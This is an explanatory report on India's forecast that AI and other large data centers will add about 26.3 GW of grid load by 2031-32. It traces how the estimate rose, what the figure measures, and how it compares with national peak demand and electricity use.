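# India's forecast of 26.3 GW of power demand from AI data centers by 2031-32

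## What did the government say, and what does 26.3 GW measure?

On Monday 27 July 2026 Shripad Naik, India's Minister of State for Power, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that artificial intelligence (AI) data centers would add 26.3 gigawatts (GW) of load to the national grid by 2031-32, the fiscal year from April 2031 to March 2032. A data center is a building or campus of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere, and its load is the power it draws from the grid. The forecast was a large increase for the Indian industry. In December 2025 Naik had told the same house that the country's data centers consumed around 1 GW, according to KNN India's *Data Centres Consume 1 GW Power, Demand Seen Rising Over 13 GW* (2025), and in March 2026 the government still expected their demand to reach only 13.56 GW by 2031-32.

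### The reply of 27 July 2026

In a written answer, Naik projected "an additional load of 26.3 GW from Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Centres" and expected renewable capacity to be the main source of supply, according to the news agency ANI's *AI Data Centre Boom to Drive 26.3 GW Power Demand, Renewables Lead* (2026). The quoted wording comes from press reports, not the parliamentary record, but Business Standard and Baruah, a correspondent for the newspaper Mint, print nearly the same sentence. Some accounts date the statement to August, but S&P Global's *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI data centers* (2026), published on 28 July, dates it to 27 July.

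The reply was mainly about whether India's grid and power plants are keeping up with demand, with little on data centers. According to Financial Express, Naik cited a forecast that peak demand, the highest load on the whole grid at any moment in a year, would rise from 289 GW in 2026-27 to 388 GW in 2031-32. He also cited a plan to spend about Rs 9.16 lakh crore (9.16 trillion rupees) on transmission between 2022 and 2032. He said that from April 2023 to the end of June 2026, India added about 21.1 GW of coal-fired capacity and 116.5 GW of renewable capacity, including 95.4 GW of solar, 14.8 GW of wind and 5.1 GW of large hydroelectric plants. Over the same period, non-fossil sources rose from 43% to 54.2% of installed capacity, the most that all power plants could produce at once.

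The press accounts of the reply don't define the 26.3 GW figure or break it down by project or year. A figure in gigawatts can refer to several different quantities, and for data centers these differ by many gigawatts.

### Power, energy and load factor

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), and measures the rate at which a customer uses electricity, or a plant produces it, at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of electricity and equals one billion kilowatt-hours, which Indian documents call one billion units (BU). A plant that produces 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) delivers 8.76 TWh. To convey the scale of data center demand, ThePrint converted the 26,408 gigawatt-hours (26.4 TWh) that Jharkhand, a state of 38 million people, used in 2022-23 into a continuous draw of about 3,000 MW, or 3 GW.

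India as a whole required 1,707.5 TWh of electricity in 2025-26, according to the Ministry of Power's *Rising Electricity Demand* (2026), part of a set of answers to the lower house on 23 July. That is an average load of about 195 GW, but load reached a record 270.8 GW in May 2026. In July it reached 270 GW at 2:55 pm on the 16th, and the highest load outside solar hours was 253 GW, at 10:28 pm on the 14th, according to Power Foundation of India's *Monthly Snapshot India Power Sector* (2026). The evening load is smaller but can be harder to meet, because solar plants have stopped producing by then.

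Load factor links the two kinds of unit. It is the average load divided by the maximum load, or by the load for which a customer has a contract. A household with a 5-kilowatt connection that draws half a kilowatt on average has a load factor of 10%. The whole Indian grid does far better, since millions of customers reach their own peaks at different times. S&P Global reported the 289 GW forecast for 2026-27 as a rise of 17.96% on the year, which implies a peak of about 245 GW in 2025-26. An average of 195 GW against a peak of 245 GW gives a load factor of about 80%. For any customer, the electricity used in a year follows from a short formula:

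TWh per year = maximum load in GW × load factor × 8.76

India had 548.86 GW of installed capacity in June 2026, about twice its record peak demand, but the extra capacity was not all available as a reserve because solar panels produce nothing at night and wind turbines run below their maximum most of the time. Renewable plants, including large dams, supplied 28% of India's electricity in 2025-26, although by June 2026 these plants and the country's few nuclear reactors together made up more than half of its capacity.

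### From servers to grid load

Most of the electricity a data center uses goes to its IT equipment, which includes servers, storage and network machines. This equipment turns nearly all of its power into heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that remove the heat also need power. Some electricity is also lost in the transformers that lower the grid's voltage and in the battery-backed supply that keeps the servers running through an interruption.

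Developers often describe a site by its IT capacity, the most power that its computing equipment can draw. The grid has to supply more than that, and engineers call the ratio of total power to IT power the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE). ETV Bharat's *India Pushes For Greener Data Centres As Capacity Nearly Quadruples* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Standards covers PUE in its data center standards. For example, a site with 100 MW of IT capacity and an assumed PUE of 1.4 draws 140 MW from the grid when every server runs at full power, with 100 MW going to the IT equipment and 40 MW to cooling and losses. Real sites' PUEs differ with climate and cooling design. If the servers average 70% of full power and the PUE stays at 1.4, the site draws 98 MW on average, a load factor of 70% on a 140 MW connection, and uses about 0.86 TWh a year.

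The 26.3 GW figure more likely refers to grid load than to IT capacity, since Naik used the word "load" and spoke of integrating it into the grid. In that case, the same assumed ratio leaves 18.8 GW for the IT equipment. The grid would have to supply 36.8 GW if the figure is IT capacity.

An AI data center differs from a conventional one primarily in how much power it draws per rack, the tall metal cabinet that holds servers. One AI rack may need 40 to 130 kilowatts (Bajpai, 2026, *AI Data Center Electricity Demand*), while a rack of ordinary business servers draws a fraction of that. 100 MW of IT capacity would fill 2,500 AI racks at 40 kilowatts each, or about 770 at 130 kilowatts. Air cannot easily remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators of the densest racks use liquid cooling. A government statement carried in Fintech BizNews' *Data Centre Capacity Up 4 Times At 1500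 MW* (2026) includes two liquid cooling methods among those the industry is adopting to save water: direct-to-chip cooling, which pipes liquid to the processors, and immersion cooling, which submerges the servers.

The sites are also growing. *Powering India's Mega AI Campuses*, a June 2026 slide deck from the Asia Clean Energy Forum, describes a shift from conventional data centers to gigawatt-scale AI "factories". India's data centers had a total capacity of about 1,575 MW in August 2026, according to an IT ministry figure reported by ETV Bharat, which is less than two 1 GW campuses would have.

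Indian data centers now draw about 1 GW on average, which is less than their capacity, according to two independent estimates. Webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026) reported that Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government's policy institute NITI Aayog, put their share of national electricity consumption at around 0.5% in October. Half a percent of 1,707.5 TWh is 8.5 TWh, or just under 1 GW on average, which fits the 1 GW that Naik gave in December 2025. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates 10 TWh for 2025, or about 1.1 GW on average, according to The Indian Express' *AI data centres to add 26.3 GW load by 2031-32*. Wood Mackenzie also counts more capacity than the IT ministry does, 2.2 GW in 2025, so the average draw is between half and two thirds of capacity, depending on which capacity figure is used. Part of the gap probably comes from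 new halls that customers have yet to fill. Campuses that train AI models around the clock could use more of their capacity, so today's ratio is a weak guide to 2031-32.

### What the 26.3 GW counts

News reports differed on whether 26.3 GW is a total or an addition to existing demand. Business Standard wrote that demand from AI data centers would rise to 26.3 GW, and Baruah that data centers would consume 26.3 GW. Financial Express kept closer to the government's reply and called it an extra load. In October, Ghanshyam Prasad, who chairs the Central Electricity Authority, the government's power planning body, spoke of growth from under 2 GW to 24 or 26 GW, which sounds like a total (Webindia123, *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 24-26 GW*, 2026). The difference matters little in practice because India's existing data centers total about 2 GW at most.

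The 26.3 GW figure most likely covers large new data centers in general, with AI as the main reason for building them. Wood Mackenzie counted only 275 MW of AI-dedicated capacity in India in 2025, so a purely AI load of 26.3 GW would mean growth of nearly a hundredfold in about six years. A second Financial Express article, *India's power demand rises as data centres seek 26.3 GW*, cites a note by the brokerage JM Financial that attributes the 26.3 GW to data centers in 11 states, without limiting it to AI. Developers also request grid connections by the megawatt and can then fill the buildings with AI or conventional servers.

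It also looks like a sum of maximum loads. Ministry officials told The Indian Express that the estimate rests on the data center projects that states have received, and JM Financial adds that developers had already applied for grid connections for about 17 GW of it. An applicant for a connection asks for the most that the site may ever draw. Actual use will be lower on average, and the sites will not all hit their maximum in the same minute. If 26.3 GW is the combined maximum, the electricity it stands for depends heavily on the load factor:

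| Load factor | Average load | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.2 GW | 115 TWh |
| 67% | 17.5 GW | 154 TWh |
| 80% | 21.0 GW | 184 TWh |
| 100% | 26.3 GW | 230 TWh |

The first two rows roughly match how Indian data centers run now. The last row is an upper limit that no real fleet of data centers would reach.

### Who does what

Several public bodies help produce the forecast or meet the demand. The Ministry of Power sets national electricity policy, and the Ministry of New and Renewable Energy promotes solar and wind, according to PRS Legislative Research's analysis of their budgets. The Central Electricity Authority (CEA) forecasts demand in its periodic Electric Power Survey and plans generation and transmission. Grid India, a government-owned company, operates the national grid in real time and must keep supply and load in balance. The Ministry of Electronics and Information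 Technology, or IT ministry, deals with the data center industry and answers Parliament's questions about its capacity, cooling and efficiency. The Ministry of Power told the lower house in July that state governments and their utilities are responsible for supplying and distributing electricity to customers. Companies owned by state governments handled 93% of distribution in 2024-25, according to PRS Legislative Research.

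The states also compete for the projects. Several have data center policies that offer tax exemptions, faster approvals and cheaper renewable power, according to a Rajya Sabha reply (2025). A state therefore has reason to welcome a developer's proposal long before anyone knows whether the developer will build, and the ministry's estimate starts from such proposals. According to Baruah, the CEA plans to ask states and distribution companies, the utilities that sell electricity to most final customers, to include data center demand in their resource adequacy plans. These are rolling ten-year plans for how much generation each state must build or buy.

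## Where did the figure come from, and why did it double?

The Ministry of Power has raised its estimate for 2031-32 twice, from 5.64 GW in February 2025 to 13.56 GW in December 2025 and then to 26.3 GW in July 2026. Published accounts of its statements don't explain the increases. The number most likely doubled in 2026 because developers brought many more projects to state governments and the ministry added them up. The electricity data centers use grew much more slowly.

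| When | Who | Size at the time | Projection | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Shripad Naik, Minister of State for Power | 854 MW of IT capacity | 5.64 GW from new sites by 2031-32 | Industry report; list of 22 sites |
| 15 December 2025 | Naik | About 1 GW in use | 13.56 GW by 2031-32 | None |
| 12 March 2026 (evidence from February) | Parliament's energy committee, with a reply from the Ministry of Power | 1.20 GW of load | 13.60 GW by 2032, 16.40 GW by 2040 | "Present estimates" |
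| 13 March 2026 | Jitin Prasada, Minister of State for Electronics and IT | About 1.5 GW of capacity | 13.56 GW by 2031-32 | Ministry of Power |
| March 2026 (hearing undated) | Secretary of the IT ministry | 1.02 GW in use | 4 to 5 GW in four to five years | None |
| 27 July 2026 | Naik | Not given | "Additional" 26.3 GW by 2031-32 | Projects that states have received, according to officials |
| October 2026 | Pankaj Agarwal, Power Secretary | 1.6 GW | 26 GW in six years | None |
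| October 2026 | Ghanshyam Prasad, CEA chairperson | Under 2 GW | 24 to 26 GW, perhaps slightly more | Figure given at the same event |

### The estimates before July 2026

The earliest figure is the best documented. In February 2025 a member of the Rajya Sabha asked how much power India's existing and planned data centers would need. Naik replied in the Ministry of Power's *Regarding the Power Demand of Operational and Upcoming Data Centres in India* (2025), whose annex lists the power requirement, location and expected year of 22 planned sites. Seventeen are in Chennai and together need 2,970 MW, more than half the total. One site at Shadnagar in Telangana needs 1,500 MW. The rest are in Mumbai (700 MW), Greater Noida near Delhi (270 MW) and Visakhapatnam in Andhra Pradesh (200 MW).

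The 22 requirements sum to 5,640 MW, the figure Naik gave for 2031-32. The ministry therefore made no allowance for sites that might open late, open at a smaller size or never open. It also seems to have assembled the list by hand. Naik expected 3,535 MW of the total by 2027-28, but the sites with that date in the annex add up to 3,265 MW. The 270 MW difference equals the combined requirement of the two Greater Noida sites, which the annex dates to 2031-32.

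Ten months later the projection was 13.56 GW, 2.4 times as large. KNN India's account of the December 2025 reply gives no basis for the new figure, but reports that the government does not centrally track data centers' electricity use or have a national database of it. The same reply divided India's electricity consumption in 2023-24 into homes, shops and offices, industry, farms, railways, water pumping, street lighting and a miscellaneous group, with no separate category for data centers.

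That gap helps explain why officials disagree even about the industry's current size. In March 2026 alone, Parliament received three figures: 1.02 GW, 1.20 GW and about 1.5 GW. They differ partly because the lowest is electricity in use and the highest is capacity. Prasada gave the highest in a written answer, where he also repeated the 13.56 GW figure and credited it to the Ministry of Power, according to Rediff's *Data Centre Electricity Demand to Reach 13.56 GW by 2032*.

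The lowest estimate came from the secretary of the IT ministry, its most senior civil servant, in testimony to Parliament's committee on communications and information technology. The secretary expected consumption to double within two years and thought data centers might need 4 to 5 GW in four to five years, less than half of what the Ministry of Power was projecting. ThePrint's *India data centres consume Himachal-sized chunk of power, set to match Jharkhand* (2026) covered the testimony when the committee's report reached Parliament, but does not give the date of the hearing. Some of the report's other data stop in September 2025, so the testimony may predate the report by several months.

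The two ministries' forecasts were also for different years. If consumption doubles every two years from 1.02 GW, it passes 4 GW after four years and 8 GW after six, in roughly 2031-32. That would put the ministries about 5 GW apart for the same year. The secretary seems to have extrapolated a trend, while the Ministry of Power seems to have added up individual projects.

### Surveys and project counts

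The Central Electricity Authority's standard forecast, the Electric Power Survey, covers each state, each region and the whole country over the medium and long term (*20th Electric Power Survey of India*, 2023). Forecasts of this kind normally start from the electricity each class of customer already buys. Forecasters project those sales from past growth and expected changes in the economy, then add an allowance for uses too new to have a record.

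In its March 2026 review of the 20th survey, the CEA revised its forecast of India's electricity requirement to 3,365 TWh in 2035-36, which is growth of 6.41% a year from 2024-25. According to Power Line's *Strategic Framework* (2026), the new uses in the forecast include electric vehicles and the production of 5 million tonnes a year of green hydrogen (made with renewable electricity). The review also includes a low-growth case, in which demand reaches each level one year later. These adjustments are small because millions of existing customers account for most of the forecast.

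In a project count, officials list the data centers that companies have proposed, record how much power the companies have requested for each and by when, and add up the requests due before the target year. The Ministry of Power did this in February 2025, and its officials described a similar basis for the 26.3 GW figure to The Indian Express.

The two methods can give very different answers for a young industry. India's data center capacity grew from 375 MW in 2020 to about 1,500 MW in 2025, or roughly 32% a year. Six more years at that rate would bring it to about 8 GW, less than a third of the July figure. Agarwal expects demand to rise from 1.6 GW to 26 GW in six years, which would require growth of about 59% a year.

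Counts are higher for several reasons. Adding up maximum loads assumes that every site will be complete and full by the target year, but a new campus usually opens in phases and takes years to fill. A developer still choosing between two states may also appear on both states' lists, and the Ministry of Power has not said whether it checked for such duplicates. Applicants also have a reason to request too much connection capacity, since a site with spare capacity can expand later without a new application.

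Trend forecasts, by contrast, can miss large new projects. Visakhapatnam's past electricity sales would not lead a forecaster to expect a gigawatt campus there. A count includes such a project as soon as the developer files it, and also shows where the load will be, which grid planners need to know.

Forecasters can keep the project list but count only part of it. EPRI, an American non-profit energy research organization, did this for the United States in *Data Centers Could Consume Up to 17% of U.S. Electricity by 2030* (2026), sorting projects by stage of development. Its low case includes most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high case includes all projects under construction or in advanced planning, but only 30% of those in early planning.

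Suppose, for illustration, that 26 GW of proposals consists of 4 GW under construction, 8 GW in advanced planning and 14 GW in early planning. The ministry has not published the actual split. EPRI's low case would include at most 6 GW of this total, and its high case about 16 GW. The July figure could therefore be an accurate sum of what developers want to build and still be far above what they will build by 2031-32.

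### Why the count grew

There is only weak evidence that the estimate doubled because the government switched from a survey to a count. The 5.64 GW figure of February 2025 was already a count, and the 13.56 GW figure probably was too. The energy committee's version of that projection rises by about 2 GW a year until 2032 and then by only 0.35 GW a year until 2040. Demand for computing has no obvious reason to stall in 2032, but a list of projects would flatten in this way because few developers propose sites more than five or six years ahead. This is only suggestive, since the flattening could also come from a forecaster's assumption that the market will mature.

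ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts, central electricity body warns states* (2026) attributes the 13.6 GW and 16.4 GW figures to a CEA report and links them to the National Generation Adequacy Plan, the CEA's ten-year plan for power plants. These links don't show how the CEA arrived at the figures, and Power Line's summary of the plan has no data center figure.

If all three numbers are counts, the list must have grown. The February 2025 list covered five states, and JM Financial says the 26.3 GW figure covers 11. The old list included one site in Andhra Pradesh, of 200 MW. By April 2026, the head of an industry group there was describing a state plan for 5 GW by 2030, ThePrint reported, and Google was building a $15 billion AI data center hub in Visakhapatnam.

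In February 2026, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announced a tax holiday until 2047 to attract investment in cloud and AI data centers. A government release that day put investment already under way at about $70 billion, with about $90 billion more announced. Naik had given Parliament the 13.56 GW figure in December 2025, before the tax holiday. The estimate therefore doubled over at least seven months, longer than reports comparing July with March suggest.

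Companies were still proposing data centers in July. In the week before Naik's reply, the Indian company HCLTech signed a memorandum of understanding with Sarvam AI for a $1.5 billion AI data center in Odisha, a state with no site on the 2025 list, according to Business Standard's *AI data centres to add 26.3 GW to India's power demand*. Such memorandums are usually early and non-binding, and the growth in the count doesn't show how many projects will be completed.

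The ministry may also have begun counting projects at an earlier stage. Without a published list of projects, nobody outside the government can tell how much of the increase came from new proposals and how much from looser rules for including them.

The power ministry may already have been using a higher figure for data centers before July. Earlier in 2026 the power minister, Manohar Lal, said that AI, data centers and electric vehicles would together add 30 GW to India's peak demand over five to six years, according to Construction World's *AI and Data Centres Could Raise India's Peak Power Demand*. If data centers accounted for only 13.56 GW of that, electric vehicles would have to account for most of the remaining 16 GW.

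### The 17 GW of connection requests

For now, the figure of 17 GW of applications rests on research by JM Financial, a broker. It does not appear in press accounts of Naik's reply or in the officials' October remarks. An official total should exist, because developers file these applications with state utilities or with the Central Transmission Utility, which plans the network that links the states.

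The figure of 17 GW in applications is plausible. It would explain why the ministry had to revise its earlier estimate of 13.56 GW, which those applications would exceed. The remaining 9 GW or so, about a third of the July figure, would be projects that developers have discussed with a state but not yet applied to connect.

### What "additional" means

Naik's phrase "additional load" could mean three totals for 2031-32. If the 26.3 GW is added to what data centers draw today, the total is about 28 GW. If it is added to the 13.56 GW the government had already projected, the total is almost 40 GW. Naik may also have meant that data centers will draw 26.3 GW in total, and that this load as a whole is new to the grid.

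The October statements support the last reading. Agarwal, the most senior civil servant in the Ministry of Power, told a CEA event that demand from data centers would rise from 1.6 GW to 26 GW over the next six years, Business Standard reported. So 26 GW is the total, and the increase is 24.4 GW. Prasad's range is also a total, but it adds little as a second estimate because he was probably repeating the number from Agarwal's speech. In The Tribune's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 24–26 GW*, he refers to "what has been said today".

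Neither statement is compatible with 40 GW. The Indian Express and Business Standard had also treated the July figure as a replacement for the 13.56 GW figure, calling it almost double.

The total is more likely to be about 26 GW than 28 GW, with an uncertainty of around 2 GW. The case for 28 GW is that a count of proposed sites leaves out those already operating, and in February 2025 the ministry listed existing capacity and new demand separately. But Agarwal is unlikely to have rounded 27.9 GW down to 26. Prasad also said that the CEA had already factored this growth into its demand projections. Whether the forecast national peak of 388 GW includes it is a separate question from the total for data centers.

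Not every official has adopted the new figure. Webindia123 reported in October that Abhay Karandikar of NITI Aayog expected data centers to use up to 2% of India's electricity over the next decade. Two percent of the 3,365 TWh forecast for 2035-36 is 67 TWh, or an average of 7.7 GW. Data centers with 26 GW of demand would use that little only if their load factor were about 30%, well below today's level. Karandikar therefore seems to expect a much smaller industry than Agarwal does.

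### The lower figure in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Business Standard reported that the Ministry of Power had told the parliamentary energy committee to expect 13.6 GW by 2032 and around 16.4 GW by 2040. These numbers are from the previous winter, so they do not mean that the ministry went back to its old estimate four months after doubling it.

Both appear in the Standing Committee on Energy's eleventh report, *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). The committee questioned ministry officials on 23 February and gave them five days to send written answers to anything they could not answer in full. It adopted the report on 10 March and presented it on 12 March. The evidence is therefore about five months older than Naik's reply of 27 July.

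The December article cites the committee's fourteenth report, which appears to follow up the eleventh. That report includes the 2026-27 capacity targets the committee requested in March. It also repeats the ministry's earlier answer on data centers almost word for word. The newest data Business Standard cites from it are from June 2026, so the ministry probably sent its material before the July revision.

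The 16.4 GW figure for 2040 is less well sourced than the article suggests. In the March report, the ministry's quoted answer gives only the 13.60 GW for 2032. The 2040 figure appears in the committee's own text, without a source. The July estimate has also superseded it, since the ministry now expects about 10 GW more, eight years sooner. The March and July figures conflict only if they are read as forecasts made at the same time.

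### What the 21st Electric Power Survey is to settle

The ministry also told the committee in early 2026 that a firmer number should come from the 21st Electric Power Survey. The CEA is carrying out the survey, which is meant to assess demand from AI, other large data centers and other new loads. The results will go into the National Electricity Plan for 2027-28 to 2036-37, which the ministry intends to release by March 2027. Indian law requires the CEA to issue such a plan every five years, so a data center forecast left out of this edition might not be included for years, although the CEA also reviews its separate plan for power plants every year.

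The July figure is a national total for a single year, and planners need more detail. A survey that follows the pattern of the 20th will forecast demand by state and year, both as electricity used and as peak load. To do this for data centers, the CEA has to decide what share of the proposed projects to count, how quickly they will fill and how much of their maximum load they will draw at the hour of the national peak. Each of these choices could change the result by several gigawatts.

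Much of the information has to come from the states. In spring 2026 the CEA told states with many data centers, including Andhra Pradesh, Telangana and Tamil Nadu, to forecast data center demand and plan enough generation and transmission to meet it, according to ThePrint. Outlook Business reported in April that the CEA was reassessing national demand because data centers clustered in a few states could distort consumption there. The CEA already checks the distribution companies' resource adequacy plans.

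The CEA told the energy committee that states had failed to send data in time for its adequacy studies, and that it had only one license for the software it uses to plan new power plants. The ministry replied that the data now arrived regularly by email and that an online portal would open during 2026-27. The ministry also planned to launch a separate framework for sharing electricity data in October. This would make it easier to combine data from different utilities, but companies would join voluntarily.

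The survey could also repeat the earlier count. The 26.3 GW figure is based on developers' proposals held by state governments. If distribution companies copy those proposals into their ten-year plans at full size, and the CEA adds the plans together, the survey will produce a similar total without testing it. Discounting projects by stage, as in EPRI's scenarios, would prevent this, but neither the ministry nor the CEA has said whether the survey will do so. In early December 2026 the survey was still under way, less than four months before the plan is due.

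## How large is 26.3 GW beside India's total demand?

If developers build all the data centers in the forecast, their 26.3 GW of demand would be about 7% of India's forecast peak in 2031-32. They would probably use 4 to 6% of the country's electricity that year and account for about a quarter of the forecast rise in peak demand. These shares depend on a forecast of total demand that the CEA seems to have made before the ministry counted most of the data center projects.

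### Share of peak demand

The 289 GW and 388 GW peaks that Naik cited in July come from the Central Electricity Authority's mid-term review of the 20th Electric Power Survey. The authority's *National Generation Adequacy Plan (2026-27 to 2035-36)* (2026), issued on 19 March, includes the review's figures, which put the peak at 459 GW in 2035-36.

The forecast 26.3 GW is 6.8% of the 388 GW peak demand projected for 2031-32. Peak demand is projected to rise by 99 GW between 2026-27 and 2031-32, and Agarwal's October figures imply that data center demand will grow by 24.4 GW over about the same period, which is about a quarter of the rise. That share depends on the projected 2026-27 peak of 289 GW, which demand had not reached by July 2026. Measured from the actual 2025-26 peak of 245 GW, the rise to 388 GW is 143 GW, and the 24.4 GW from data centers is about 17% of it.

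Peak load matters most to network planners, because lines and transformers have to carry the highest load even if it lasts only an hour. In its transmission plan, *National Electricity Plan Volume II* (2024), the Central Electricity Authority told a commenter that it does not factor electrical energy into transmission planning, which is based on load in megawatts.

The 6.8% probably overstates what data centers will add to the peak. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre capacity as a share of peak demand by selected country* describes ratios of this kind, in a note, as an upper bound. Data centers do not all run at full capacity, they may not reach their maximum when the rest of the grid does, and some can cut their load or run their own generators at the peak. If India's data centers drew 60% of their combined maximum in the peak hour, they would add 15.8 GW, or about 4% of 388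 GW. These factors may lower the share less in India than in cooler countries, though, because hot afternoons raise demand from air conditioners and data center cooling at the same time.

### Share of electricity use

Data centers drawing 26.3 GW all year would use about 230 TWh. If their average draw were lower, they would use proportionally less.

Turning these amounts into shares requires a national total for 2031-32. The original survey forecast an electricity requirement of 2,473.8 TWh and a peak demand of 366.4 GW, according to a ministerial answer to the Parliament of India. The mid-term review raised the peak and very likely the electricity requirement too, but published summaries of the review give the requirement only for 2034-35 (3,215 TWh) and 2035-36 (3,365 TWh).

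India's electricity demand in 2031-32 can be estimated at between about 2,620 and 2,800 TWh. The lower figure starts from 1,694 TWh in 2024-25 and applies the review's average growth rate of 6.41% a year. The higher one works back from 2034-35 at 4.7% a year, the growth rate between the review's last two years. A figure of 2,700 TWh lies between them and implies a load factor of 79% for the whole grid. That is plausible because the same calculation gives 77% for 2024-25 and 82% for 2034-35.

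| Load factor of data centers | Average load | Electricity per year | Share of 2,700 TWh (estimate from the review) | Share of 2,474 TWh (original survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.3 GW | 230 TWh | 8.5% | 9.3% |
| 80% | 21.0 GW | 184 TWh | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 15.8 GW | 138 TWh | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| 40% | 10.5 GW | 92 TWh | 3.4% | 3.7% |

If data centers run at an 80% load factor, their share of India's electricity use is about the same as their share of peak demand, because the whole grid has nearly the same load factor. At a lower load factor, their share of electricity use is smaller than their share of the peak.

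The requirement includes electricity lost in the network, so data centers' share of consumption would be slightly higher than the table shows. The choice of load factor affects the share far more. Raising it from 40% to 80% doubles the share, while replacing the old survey with the new one changes it by less than a tenth.

### What load factor is realistic?

Data centers in India now run at about half to two thirds of their capacity. A forecast in Outlook Business' *Data Centre Boom Pushes India to Rethink Power Planning* puts capacity at almost 10 GW and electricity use at 40 to 45 TWh a year by 2030, which implies a load factor of 46 to 51%, near the lower end of that range. This is weak evidence because the article's figures for 2025 are inconsistent. It pairs 1.2 GW of capacity with 10 to 15 TWh of use, but 1.2 GW running continuously would use only 10.5 TWh. The capacity figure may leave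 out cooling, or the two numbers may come from different sources.

The load factor for the 26.3 GW could be lower than today's ratio if developers have asked for larger connections than they need. It could also be higher, because a company that has paid for AI processors loses money when they are idle. A range of 50 to 65% seems reasonable for 2031-32. At that range, the data centers would use 115 to 150 TWh that year, or 4.3 to 5.5% of the estimated national requirement.

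The government's forecast of 26.3 GW implies a lot of electricity compared with other forecasts. At a 60% load factor, India's data centers would use 138 TWh a year in 2031-32. That equals 15% of the roughly 945 TWh that data centers worldwide will use in 2030, according to an IEA projection cited by Outlook Business, which puts the world total at just under 3% of all electricity. Wood Mackenzie's *India data centre capacity to reach 12 GW by 2030* projects that Indian data centers will use 191 TWh in 2040. At an 80% load factor, the government's 26.3 GW would use nearly that much eight years earlier.

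Most of the increase in India's electricity use would still come from other customers. If the country's annual electricity requirement reaches 2,700 TWh in 2031-32, it will have risen by about 990 TWh from 2025-26. Data centers running at 60% would add nearly 130 TWh, about 13% of the increase.

### The official reassurances

Two officials played down these shares in October 2026, but only Abhay Karandikar of NITI Aayog gave a number. At the release of a framework for assessing data center proposals, he said data centers may reach "up to 1 to 2 per cent" of electricity demand "in the coming decade or so". Webindia123's headline used 2%, the top of that range. He put the current share in the United States and Europe at 2 to 5%.

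Two percent of India's forecast electricity demand for 2035-36 is 67 TWh. Data centers with 26.3 GW of demand would use that little in a year only if their load factor were 29%, and for one percent it would have to be about 15%. A company would have little reason to build a campus and leave more than two thirds of its capacity unused.

Karandikar was most likely using an older forecast. The government's previous forecast was 13.56 GW, which would use 67 TWh a year at a load factor of 57%, close to that of Indian data centers today. If so, the 2% was a sound estimate that the July forecast had made out of date. Or he may have known the new forecast and expected developers to build only about half of that capacity, which would give about the same percentage.

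Other explanations fit less well. Dividing 26.3 GW by the 1,121 GW of generating capacity that the CEA expects India to have in 2035-36 gives 2.3%, or about 2%. But Karandikar spoke of consumption, and his figure for today, 0.5%, matches data centers' share of consumption.

Data centers' share of utility demand could also be lower if they generate some of their own electricity. The main forecast in the Central Electricity Authority's *Report of 20th Electric Power Survey* (2023) covers only the utility system and leaves out electricity that customers produce on their own premises. But at a 60% load factor, data centers would have to generate about half of their electricity themselves to bring the share down to 2%, and Naik told Parliament that the load would go onto the grid.

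Prasad, the CEA's chairperson, was more careful. He accepted the new figure and said that as a percentage of overall demand "it is not going to be much", according to The Tribune. Against the 459 GW peak forecast for 2035-36, 26 GW is 5.7%. That is a modest share of the country's total fuel use, but it is also a quarter of the growth in peak demand, which is large for anyone deciding how much new capacity to build in the next five years. The 2024 forecasts barely included it.

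### Does the 388 GW forecast already include data centers?

Prasad also said that the CEA had "already factored this in our future projections". If so, the 388 GW forecast includes the 26.3 GW. If the CEA left some of the load out, peak demand will be higher than the forecast, all else being equal.

The CEA's forecast of a 388 GW peak for 2031-32 seems to leave out much of the data center demand. The CEA made the forecast long before the July reply and did not change it as the data center estimate rose from 5.64 GW to 26.3 GW.

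| Date | Forecast peak in 2031-32 | Government's data center estimate for 2031-32 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 366 GW | None found |
| July 2024 | 384 GW | None found |
| October 2024 | 388 GW | None found |
| February 2025 | 388 GW | 5.64 GW |
| March 2026 | 388 GW | 13.56 GW |
| July 2026 | 388 GW | 26.3 GW |

The 388 GW figure dates from the October 2024 transmission plan, for which the CEA took its demand figures from a draft revision of the 20th survey. A June 2025 document from the government's Press Information Bureau describes the plan as meeting a 388 GW peak by 2032. Down To Earth's *As told to Parliament (July 28, 2025)* (2025) reports that Naik gave the Rajya Sabha the same number on 28 July 2025, a year before the reply on AI data centers.

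The forecast had also risen because demand was growing faster. In July 2024 Agarwal said that peak demand would reach 384 GW and "may easily cross 400 GW" because demand had grown so fast in some states over the previous two years, according to Rediff's *India's Peak Power Demand to Exceed 400 GW by 2031-32* (2024). If the 388 GW did include 26.3 GW for data centers, all other demand would be 362 GW, which is less than the CEA's 2022 forecast for the whole country, made before this faster growth led it to raise the total.

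Sources differ on whether the Central Electricity Authority (CEA) included data centers in its demand forecasts. Its *20th EPS Report* (2022) lists electric vehicles, rooftop solar, the national hydrogen program and a scheme for solar-powered farm pumps as factors it considered. The list ends with "etc.", so it doesn't rule out data centers. The 2024 transmission plan has a separate heading for supplying hydrogen factories but none for data centers. Power Line's account of the mid-term review doesn't mention data centers among the new uses of electricity. Down To Earth's *India's power capacity to double to 1,121 GW by 2035-36* does, but doesn't give the load the CEA assumed for them.

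The Ministry of Power's evidence to the parliamentary energy committee suggests that the current forecast doesn't fully account for data centers. The ministry said that the increase from AI and other large data centers "is being ascertained" in the 21st survey, according to Business Standard's *AI, data centre load to figure in power ministry's revised demand outlook*. It would have little need to do this if the current forecast already included a full estimate.

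Prasad may still be right about the CEA's current work. He spoke in October 2026, when the 21st survey was under way, and "our future projections" could mean that survey's drafts rather than the published 388 GW. The March 2026 review probably includes some data center load, perhaps the 13.56 GW the government was using then, but not the full 26.3 GW.

The size of the omission depends on how much data center demand the CEA included in its forecast. The table below assumes that every data center draws its maximum in the peak hour and that the rest of the forecast is right.

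| Data center load already in the forecast | Load left out | Peak demand in 2031-32 |
|---|---|---|
| 26.3 GW | None | 388 GW |
| 13.6 GW | 12.7 GW | 401 GW |
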